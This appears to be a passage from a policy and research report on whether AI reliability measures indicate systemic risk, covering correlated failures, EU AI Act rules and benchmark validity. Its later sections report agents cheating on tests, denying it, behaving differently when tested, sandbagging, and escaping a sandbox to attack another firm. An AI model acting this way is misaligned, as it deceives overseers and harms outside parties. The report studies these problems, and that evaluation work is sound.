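Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance. Correlations were higher between more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence for the trend with capability is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only seven models and are not independent.

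Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were copies of one language model. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Depending on the model, between 42% and 68% of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

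Similar behaviour therefore helped the market when the agents had good information and harmed it when they were all misled. The simulation is weaker evidence for the claim in the title, that better models can create riskier systems. It compared only three models, and the comments explicitly told agents to trade on the lower estimate. It also had no lenders or other assets, so it could not show whether mispricing would spread to the rest of the financial system.

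Officials have become more concerned, but they do not describe an existing crisis. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The following month, *AI and Financial Stability* (Oezcan, 2025) summarised the view of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which advises the G20, that adoption was "not yet transformational" and that existing rules already addressed many of the vulnerabilities.

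The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes more capable agents as a growing source of operational risk and of deeper connections between firms that share technologies and providers. It also describes the UK financial system as resilient, but the recent shocks came mainly from energy prices, government debt and changing expectations about AI companies' profits. They did not test what happens when many AI agents make the same mistake.

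Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that such agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended, but that their use in systemically important functions is still limited. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% used agents that could act within set limits, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

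Regulators have little data on how similarly these systems behave. The FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) suggests indicators for tracking AI use and firms' dependence on a few suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's finding that market correlations and dependence on suppliers are particularly difficult to monitor. The central banks' simulation, BIS's *Project Logos*, will test language-model agents as portfolio managers, partly to find out what makes them act alike and whether they amplify stress.

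### What could interrupt the chains

Competition, varied deployments, human review and circuit breakers could each stop an error before it causes widespread harm. A trader who notices that others have mispriced an asset can profit by correcting the price, as the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulated market did when their information was good. A firm might also gain by using a different model from its rivals. But Ross and colleagues point out that every firm has a reason to choose the most capable model, and in their tests the most capable models behaved most alike. The simulation did not let firms choose their models, so it cannot show which incentive is stronger.

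Using different models reduces the size of failures if the models' errors are independent. Suppose the 1,000 institutions in the earlier example split evenly between five such models. The standard deviation of the number of institutions affected falls from 99 to 44. The chance that at least one model fails rises from 1% to 4.9%, but each failure affects 200 institutions instead of 1,000.

Real models offer only part of this benefit. In the study of programs written by 12 models, groups of different models failed together less often than copies of one model, but the improvement was limited. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers or model families may overstate the variety in a system.

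*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's point of view, estimates that three providers hold 80% of the market. It adds that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup protects well against an outage, which everybody notices, but not against a plausible wrong answer, because nobody knows to switch.

Human review can reduce a shared failure but not eliminate it. If all 1,000 institutions receive the same wrong answer and each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of catching it, about 400 will still act on it. The reliance experiments suggest that feedback and rewards for accuracy improve reviewers' chances of catching errors. Agents can also help by passing unusual cases to people, as one did with atypical and possibly fraudulent instructions in a payments simulation described in *From prompts to payments*. But review becomes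 harder as agents act faster and more often. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measure, such as the size of a price fall, crosses a set limit. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from US share values. Prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, which suggests that even a short halt can stop a self-reinforcing fall. The Bank of England is researching "kill switches" for AI trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

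Vaid's experiments suggest that early intervention matters for groups of agents too. When the record did not mark a cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated if no honest teammate warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

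A halt also needs a signal to trigger it. Everybody in a market can see prices within seconds, but a wrong drug dose or a false statement in a legal file produces no comparable signal. Somebody has to recognise a shared error of this kind before it can be stopped.

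## How regulators classify and assess models with systemic risk

A hospital or bank cannot correct the model it buys, so the EU AI Act places duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The Act classifies models as having systemic risk mostly by their capability and reach, and their developers must then assess and reduce the risks. Calibration, consistency and robustness play almost no part in the classification. Resistance to attack has a clear place in the assessment, but calibration and consistency have only a minor one.

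### Classification under Article 51

Under Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A common estimate of training compute is

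operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. Training takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. But Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If another model of the same size generated 2 trillion of the tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

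The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under the Commission's guidelines this argument should rest on the model's capabilities. A developer could therefore succeed by showing that a model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but probably not by showing that it is unusually well calibrated.

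The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The annex also covers capability benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Frequently giving confident wrong answers does not by itself meet any of these criteria.

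### An unchanged threshold

Recital 111 describes training compute as only one approximation of capability. Under the recital, the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks, and both should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A reliability measure could be used in classification as one of these benchmarks if it predicted systemic risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties.

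The threshold is still 10^25. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 made to the Act. Article 51 has the same wording in the consolidated text of 27 July as in the earlier version on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority that year to rules on the criteria for designating models.

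Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given capability score is falling, by a factor of six a year according to an estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, capabilities that took 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later. A new model could then match those of 2024 and stay far below the threshold. The existence of stronger models would not make its errors less harmful, but it might not have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, which have also improved.

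### What the Code of Practice covers

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, so resistance to attack is the only aspect of reliability that the Act itself requires developers to test.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a process in which a developer identifies systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Developers who do not sign the Code have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

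Appendix 1.3 of the Code divides possible sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and affordances and other factors, such as its tools and users. Several of the listed sources correspond to properties and pathways described in earlier sections.

| Property or pathway | Closest entry in Appendix 1.3 | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources | Propensity |
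| Consistency | "Lack of performance reliability" | Propensity |
| Reasoning | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Capability |
| Robustness to attack | Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | Affordance or other factor |
| Correlated failure | Number of business users and end users | Affordance or other factor |
| Misplaced trust | Use that does not match the model's capabilities or propensities | Affordance or other factor |
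| Spread between agents | Interactions with other AI models or systems | Affordance or other factor |

The Code's terms correspond only loosely to the properties in the table. Hallucination means making false statements, and a perfectly calibrated model can still make many of them. The Code does not define "performance reliability", so a developer could interpret it as accuracy, consistency or both. Reasoning differs from the other properties in the table because improving it increases the risk. Reducing hallucination weakens a propensity that the Code lists, but planning better over long periods strengthens a listed capability.

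One of the Code's examples of a safety measure is removing training data that might make a model's chain of thought unfaithful. Under the Code, outside evaluators who monitor a released model should also normally have access to its chain of thought, if it has one.

Sources of risk matter less in the process than the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, which every signatory must assess:

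- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Unreliability is not on this list. For each specified risk, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also base them on its propensities. A developer could therefore follow the Code without setting a limit on calibration error or on variation between repeated attempts.

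A dangerous capability is still dangerous when it is inconsistent, which is a good reason to base these tiers on capability. Suppose an agent completes a cyberattack in only 20% of its attempts. A company that needs an agent to work every time would find that success rate almost useless, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

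Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The Code requires them to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents, threats to economic security and false content. Correlated errors in medical advice could qualify, since under the Code a risk is more systemic if it grows with a model's reach or can set off chain reactions. But Hacker and colleagues think the Act supports a narrow definition of systemic risk, which could let a developer leave out errors that older models share.

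The Act deals with unreliability more directly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the July amendments postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. The requirement will apply to each system separately, so if 20 firms reject the same applicants because their hiring systems use similar models, every system might still pass.

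### The quality of the evaluations

The Code sets stricter requirements for how developers test than for which aspects of reliability they measure. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. A developer can demonstrate it with large enough samples, statistical significance checks, measures to keep test questions out of the training data, and repeated runs under different conditions and prompts. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

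Consistency and robustness are therefore criteria for a good evaluation. If a model gives dangerous chemical advice in three of ten runs, the developer should discover this by repeating the test. A model that gives inconsistent advice about drug doses gets the same scrutiny only if the developer has already identified medical errors as a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues use "calibrated" to describe evaluations whose results are a suitable proxy for real behaviour, not a model's confidence.

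Developers must also try to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it better tools, more test-time compute or further training. They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must test safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning that could remove them. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must normally take part, unless the developer searches early and cannot find qualified ones.

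The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show how a test works but are poor evidence about rare behaviour. If one output in ten has a serious flaw, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples will contain it.

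### The "similarly safe" comparison

A developer can avoid some of this work by showing that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared or one that has already completed the full assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies under three conditions:

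- the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error
- no known difference, including in propensities or safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially

If a model qualifies, the developer needs neither independent evaluators nor a published summary of the model's safety report.

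Under the benchmark condition, a lower score counts as safer. This makes sense for a test of weapons knowledge, but not for a test where a high score is good, such as one of jailbreak resistance, because a less resistant model would also score lower. The third condition should cover a loss of reliability that the developer knows about, but it does not itself require a test that would detect one.

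Random variation is another difficulty. Suppose a new model is as capable as the reference model and is tested on ten independent benchmarks, with an even chance of scoring higher on each. The chance that it scores higher on none of them is about 1 in 1,000. The permitted margin of error is meant to prevent such accidental failures. But the Code also requires a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors, so a developer has to decide how large an increase to dismiss as noise.

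### Proposals for better classification

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, has published proposals that would make classification depend less on training compute. European Commission (2025) describes a collection of six studies by outside experts, three of which propose criteria based on capability, safety benchmarks and reach. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

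Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a weighted score for high-impact capabilities. It combines benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). The weights come from principal component analysis, which *Safetywashing* also uses for its capability index. Regulators would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold.

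In a simplified version that weights four benchmarks equally, a reference model with scores of 80, 70, 85 and 90 would set the threshold at 81.25. A new model with scores of 85, 60, 90 and 92 would average 81.75 and exceed the threshold, despite scoring 10 points lower on the second benchmark. All four benchmarks measure only whether answers are right, so a confident error would count the same as a hesitant one.

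Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months and taking precautions against developers who deliberately underperform to avoid classification. Six months is a long time between updates, because time horizons would roughly triple in that period if they double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that considers harmful tendencies as well as capability, arguing that capability alone does not determine whether a model is dangerous. All models would first take fairly cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests for particular risks.

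Vanschoren says safety benchmarks are more precisely called "risk and reliability benchmarks", but the study's examples mostly concern misuse, deception and autonomy. None tests calibration or consistency across repeated attempts. Some, such as METR's time horizon and TruthfulQA, also overlap heavily with capability, so a second trigger based on them would mostly select the same models as the first.

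The study acknowledges that many safety benchmarks are immature and cover only narrow risks. Article 51 is also a legal obstacle because its first route depends on capabilities alone. A model with dangerous tendencies but ordinary capabilities would therefore probably need an individual decision by the Commission.

Of the proposed criteria, reach fits correlated failure best. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) argue that some risks, such as those from biased models, depend on wide use and can arise even when a model is far from the most advanced. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model and propose that developers report it when it exceeds certain thresholds.

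This definition of reach would miss much of a model's influence through institutions. If 50 loan officers use a model to assess a million applicants, its reach is 50, because the applicants aren't counted. Reach also measures only size, one of the three criteria that financial regulators use.

### How well existing benchmarks fit the Code

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to match each one with the Code's list, after comparing the model's judgements with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

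On average, 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned lack of performance reliability. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence regulators need.

The study classified what questions could test, not what developers calculate from the answers, so the first two figures do not show that developers already measure reliability thoroughly. Prandi and colleagues define lack of performance reliability as inconsistent or unpredictable behaviour across similar inputs. Developers cannot detect this if they ask each question once and report accuracy. A wrong answer to a knowledge question may count as a hallucination, but without a confidence figure it cannot be used to assess calibration. Humanity's Last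 Exam, which does collect confidence figures, supplied only 1.3% of the questions.

Prandi and colleagues found no questions about loss of control partly because of the benchmarks they chose. BBQ, a test of social bias, and MMLU together supplied 89% of the questions. They left out programming tests and did not include specialised ones such as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their result is good evidence about widely used general benchmarks, but not about everything that developers test.

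A newer project, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, starts from the four specified risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They changed each item in four ways: paraphrasing it, making its tone more or less formal, presenting the request differently, and asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed each item in a realistic scenario with invented documents and instructions.

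The index leaves out scores on the original items because models may have seen those items in training. Its average gives equal weight to the changed items and the scenarios. The worst-case score counts only a model's lowest result on each item. The table shows six of the models, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Original items | Changed items | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
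|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 had the same average score, but their worst-case scores differed by more than 14 points. Gemma's unsafe answers were concentrated on fewer items, while Llama had at least one weak result on many more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 21 points lower in scenarios than on the original items, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored six points higher.

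Part of the drop from average to worst case occurs because the worst case takes the lowest of five results for each item. If every result were either safe or unsafe and the five results for an item were independent, Claude Haiku 4.5's worst-case score would be about 53. Its actual score was 73.2, which means that its failures tend to fall on the same items. The index has only one score per condition, which is too few to separate the effect of a change in wording from random variation between runs. A human rater also judged that only 83% of 96 sampled changes kept the original harm, and only 67% of those about manipulation did.

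Users can decide how much a model's capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c is the model's score on Artificial Analysis' capability index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the combined score is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose model J has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, while model K has 60 and 20. At a capability weight of 0, only the safety score counts, and J leads by 85 to 60. At 0.5, J scores √(85 × 40) = 58 and K scores √(60 × 80) = 69. K overtakes J at a weight of about one-third, and there is no empirical basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

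The index measures how robustly models avoid harmful behaviour when wording and context change, but not their calibration or their consistency when the same request is repeated. Emmerson and colleagues state that the index is neither a complete measure of systemic risk nor a test of legal compliance. Readers may miss these limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

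### Enforcement and the US comparison

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand information, test models itself, require corrective measures, and restrict or withdraw a model in serious cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so developers may change their practices without any public decision.

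The AI Office's first major cases concern control over agents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. This focus matches *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), which names the four specified risks, threats to fundamental rights, and AI acting outside human control, but not unreliable answers.

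The main US measures do not set reliability scores either. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. If their developers have annual revenue above $500 million, they must publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The law does not require them to measure calibration, consistency or robustness. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps concern how companies organise their oversight. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

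## Whether these measures are valid indicators of systemic risk

Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so regulators and users need measurable indicators of it. A valid indicator must measure the property it is named after, change in a known direction as risk rises, and give warning early enough for someone to act. It must also continue to do these things once developers try to improve their scores on it.

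| Test | Calibration | Reasoning and consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures what it names | Partly, since results depend on how testers obtain confidence | Partly, since right answers can come from memory or cheating | Only for the changes testers tried |
| Known direction | Mostly lowers risk | No: fewer accidents, but more effective misuse | Resistance to misuse lowers risk, but tolerance of faults can raise it |
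| Warning in time | Possible before release, but no proven link with incidents | Same | Same |
| Survives optimisation | Poorly | Poorly where agents can fool the automatic checker | Better when attackers adapt to each defence |

All these scores describe a single model, so they can measure only one contribution to systemic risk. That risk also depends on how many institutions use the model, whether their errors coincide, and what checks they have. Two models with identical scores pose very different risks if 10 hospitals use one and 10,000 use the other.

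That contribution also varies with the setting. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. A test in one of these settings would have been a poor predictor of cheating in the others.

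### The problem of direction

Better reasoning and consistency reduce accidents, but they also help people who use a model to cause harm. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-step task, such as reconciling a hospital's accounts or breaking into its network. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete the task in 82%.

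The overall effect depends on how often the model refuses malicious requests. Let r be the share of tasks the model completes once it accepts them, and s the share of malicious requests it refuses. If there are N_h honest tasks with a loss of L_h for each failure, and N_m malicious requests with a loss of L_m for each success, then

expected harm = N_h × (1 − r) × L_h + N_m × (1 − s) × r × L_m

Suppose a model receives 1 million honest tasks, where a failure costs $100 on average, and 100 malicious requests, where a success costs the victims $5 million.

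| Malicious requests refused | Harm if the model completes 80% of tasks | Harm if it completes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $60 million | $55 million |
| 70% | $140 million | $145 million |

Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% reduces accident losses by $10 million in both rows. It also increases losses from attacks by $5 million if the model refuses 90% of malicious requests, and by $15 million if it refuses 70%. With these figures, a more reliable model reduces total harm only if it refuses more than 80% of malicious requests. The real losses are unknown, so a regulator who learns only that consistency has improved cannot tell whether total risk has risen or fallen.

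The same problem can arise without a malicious user if the model itself has the wrong goals. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. Such an agent would be more likely to achieve those goals than an erratic one, which would often fail or reveal what it was doing.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They worked effectively towards something nobody had asked for, and greater consistency would probably have made them better at it.

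Calibration mostly lowers risk, because it helps honest users find errors. But good discrimination is useful to attackers too. Suppose one of ten possible attacks would work and the target will notice the first failure. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds 10% of the time, while one using a model that ranks the working attack first half the time succeeds 50% of the time.

Greater robustness is a clear sign of lower systemic risk only when it means resistance to misuse or hostile instructions. Tolerance of faults and rewordings makes an agent more dependable for everyone, including attackers. Even resistance to misuse protects society less than one model's score suggests, because attackers who do not need the most capable model can choose one with weaker safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which people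 tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, a success would take about 333 attempts on average against the most resistant model and 9 against the least resistant.

### One index or several

A single index has practical advantages. A regulator can set one threshold, and developers know what to aim for. Averaging several measures also cancels some of their random errors. Separate thresholds create more opportunities for false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests through bad luck, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

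The main disadvantage of averaging is that an improvement in one property can hide a decline in another. Suppose an index averages the share of tasks completed and the share of malicious requests refused. A model that scores 80% and 90% and a model that scores 95% and 75% both have an index of 85%. With the losses in the earlier example, expected harm is $60 million for the first model and about $124 million for the second.

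For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and calculate it separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

This formula can also hide rare but severe violations. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 40% of tasks scores 0.90, the same as an agent that commits the most serious violations (severity 1) in 10% of tasks. A regulator concerned about catastrophes needs to see frequency and severity separately.

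Separate measures are therefore better when properties affect risk in different directions. Vanschoren's proposal for the EU combines a capability trigger with separate safety benchmarks. Regulators can limit false alarms by demanding stronger evidence on each test, although the tests will then miss more models with real problems. If a safe model has only a 0.4% chance of failing each of the 12 tests, its chance of failing at least one is about 5%. An average makes more sense for several measures of the same property, such as consistency on different sets of tasks.

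### The limits of sampling

Even a perfect test result leaves room for a real failure rate. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million answers |
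|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,264 | 0.09% | 9,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 100 |

The 3,264 trials in the table match the number of answers each model gave in Humanity's First Exam. No model answered all of them correctly, but even a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who saw one failure would need roughly 470,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

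Repeated prompts weaken the evidence further. The exam's 3,264 answers come from only 544 prompts, and if a model answers a prompt the same way every time, the repeats add almost no information. If they added none, the bound for a perfect score would be 3/544, or 0.55%.

The prompts are not fully independent either, because they come in families of four similar ones. Kelly and colleagues found correlations between 0.09 and 0.20 within families for the 12 best models. If each family has m prompts and the correlation is ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

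n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.20, the 544 prompts provide as much information as about 340 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.88%, almost ten times the bound for 3,264 independent trials.

Safety engineers often need much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also analyse components and add backups. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses. Language models are poor backups for one another because they often make the same mistakes.

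The bound also depends on the test resembling real use. Even 300,000 correct answers to school mathematics problems, with no errors, would provide almost no evidence about how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

### Models that behave differently when tested

More trials do not help if a model behaves better during tests than in real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share f of real tasks, recognises a share d of tests as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then measure

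measured rate = (1 − d) × f

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate will be 1%, and running more tests will not correct it. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model could instead do badly on purpose and appear less capable than it is.

A model that detects it is being tested does not gain knowledge it lacks, so ordinary factual errors should still appear. Detection matters much more for behaviour the model can change in response, such as following rules, reporting its own mistakes or refusing a harmful request.

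Test results can also mislead without intention to deceive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI and Apollo Research, describe two well-known cases in which a system gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons. One system was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the system learned to run to the right. Another learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of pneumonia. Both could do well on a test that resembled their training data and then fail when the coin moved or the X-rays came from a new hospital.

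### Scores that improve without the property

Agents can raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the test, a form of reward hacking. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 records. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from files in the test environment. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

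Such cheating distorts measures of calibration as well as accuracy. A model that reported 41.5% confidence in every task and matched the average results would look perfectly calibrated if every pass counted as a success, but would be overconfident by more than 15 percentage points if only honest solutions counted.

The strictest anti-cheating prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, so testers who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

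Estimates of cheating also depend heavily on how carefully testers look. Kouremetis cites an audit by NIST, the US standards institute, that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Dreadnode's tests found it in 37.1% of passes. The three figures cover different models and do not all use the same denominator, but they differ so much that it is hard to be reassured by a low reported rate without knowing the method.

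Asking an agent what it did is a poor substitute for auditing its behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

NIST advises evaluators to pay more attention to loopholes as models get better at solving problems, partly because models may have learned during training to exploit them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, arguing that benchmarks must be secure by design. They identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers.

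Developers can also improve reliability scores without making their models more useful. A service that stores its first answer to every question and repeats it is perfectly consistent but no more accurate. If a change in training lowers a model's accuracy on the original questions from 90% to 81% and leaves its accuracy on changed questions at 81%, its robustness ratio rises from 0.9 to 1. A model can reach zero calibration error by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence.

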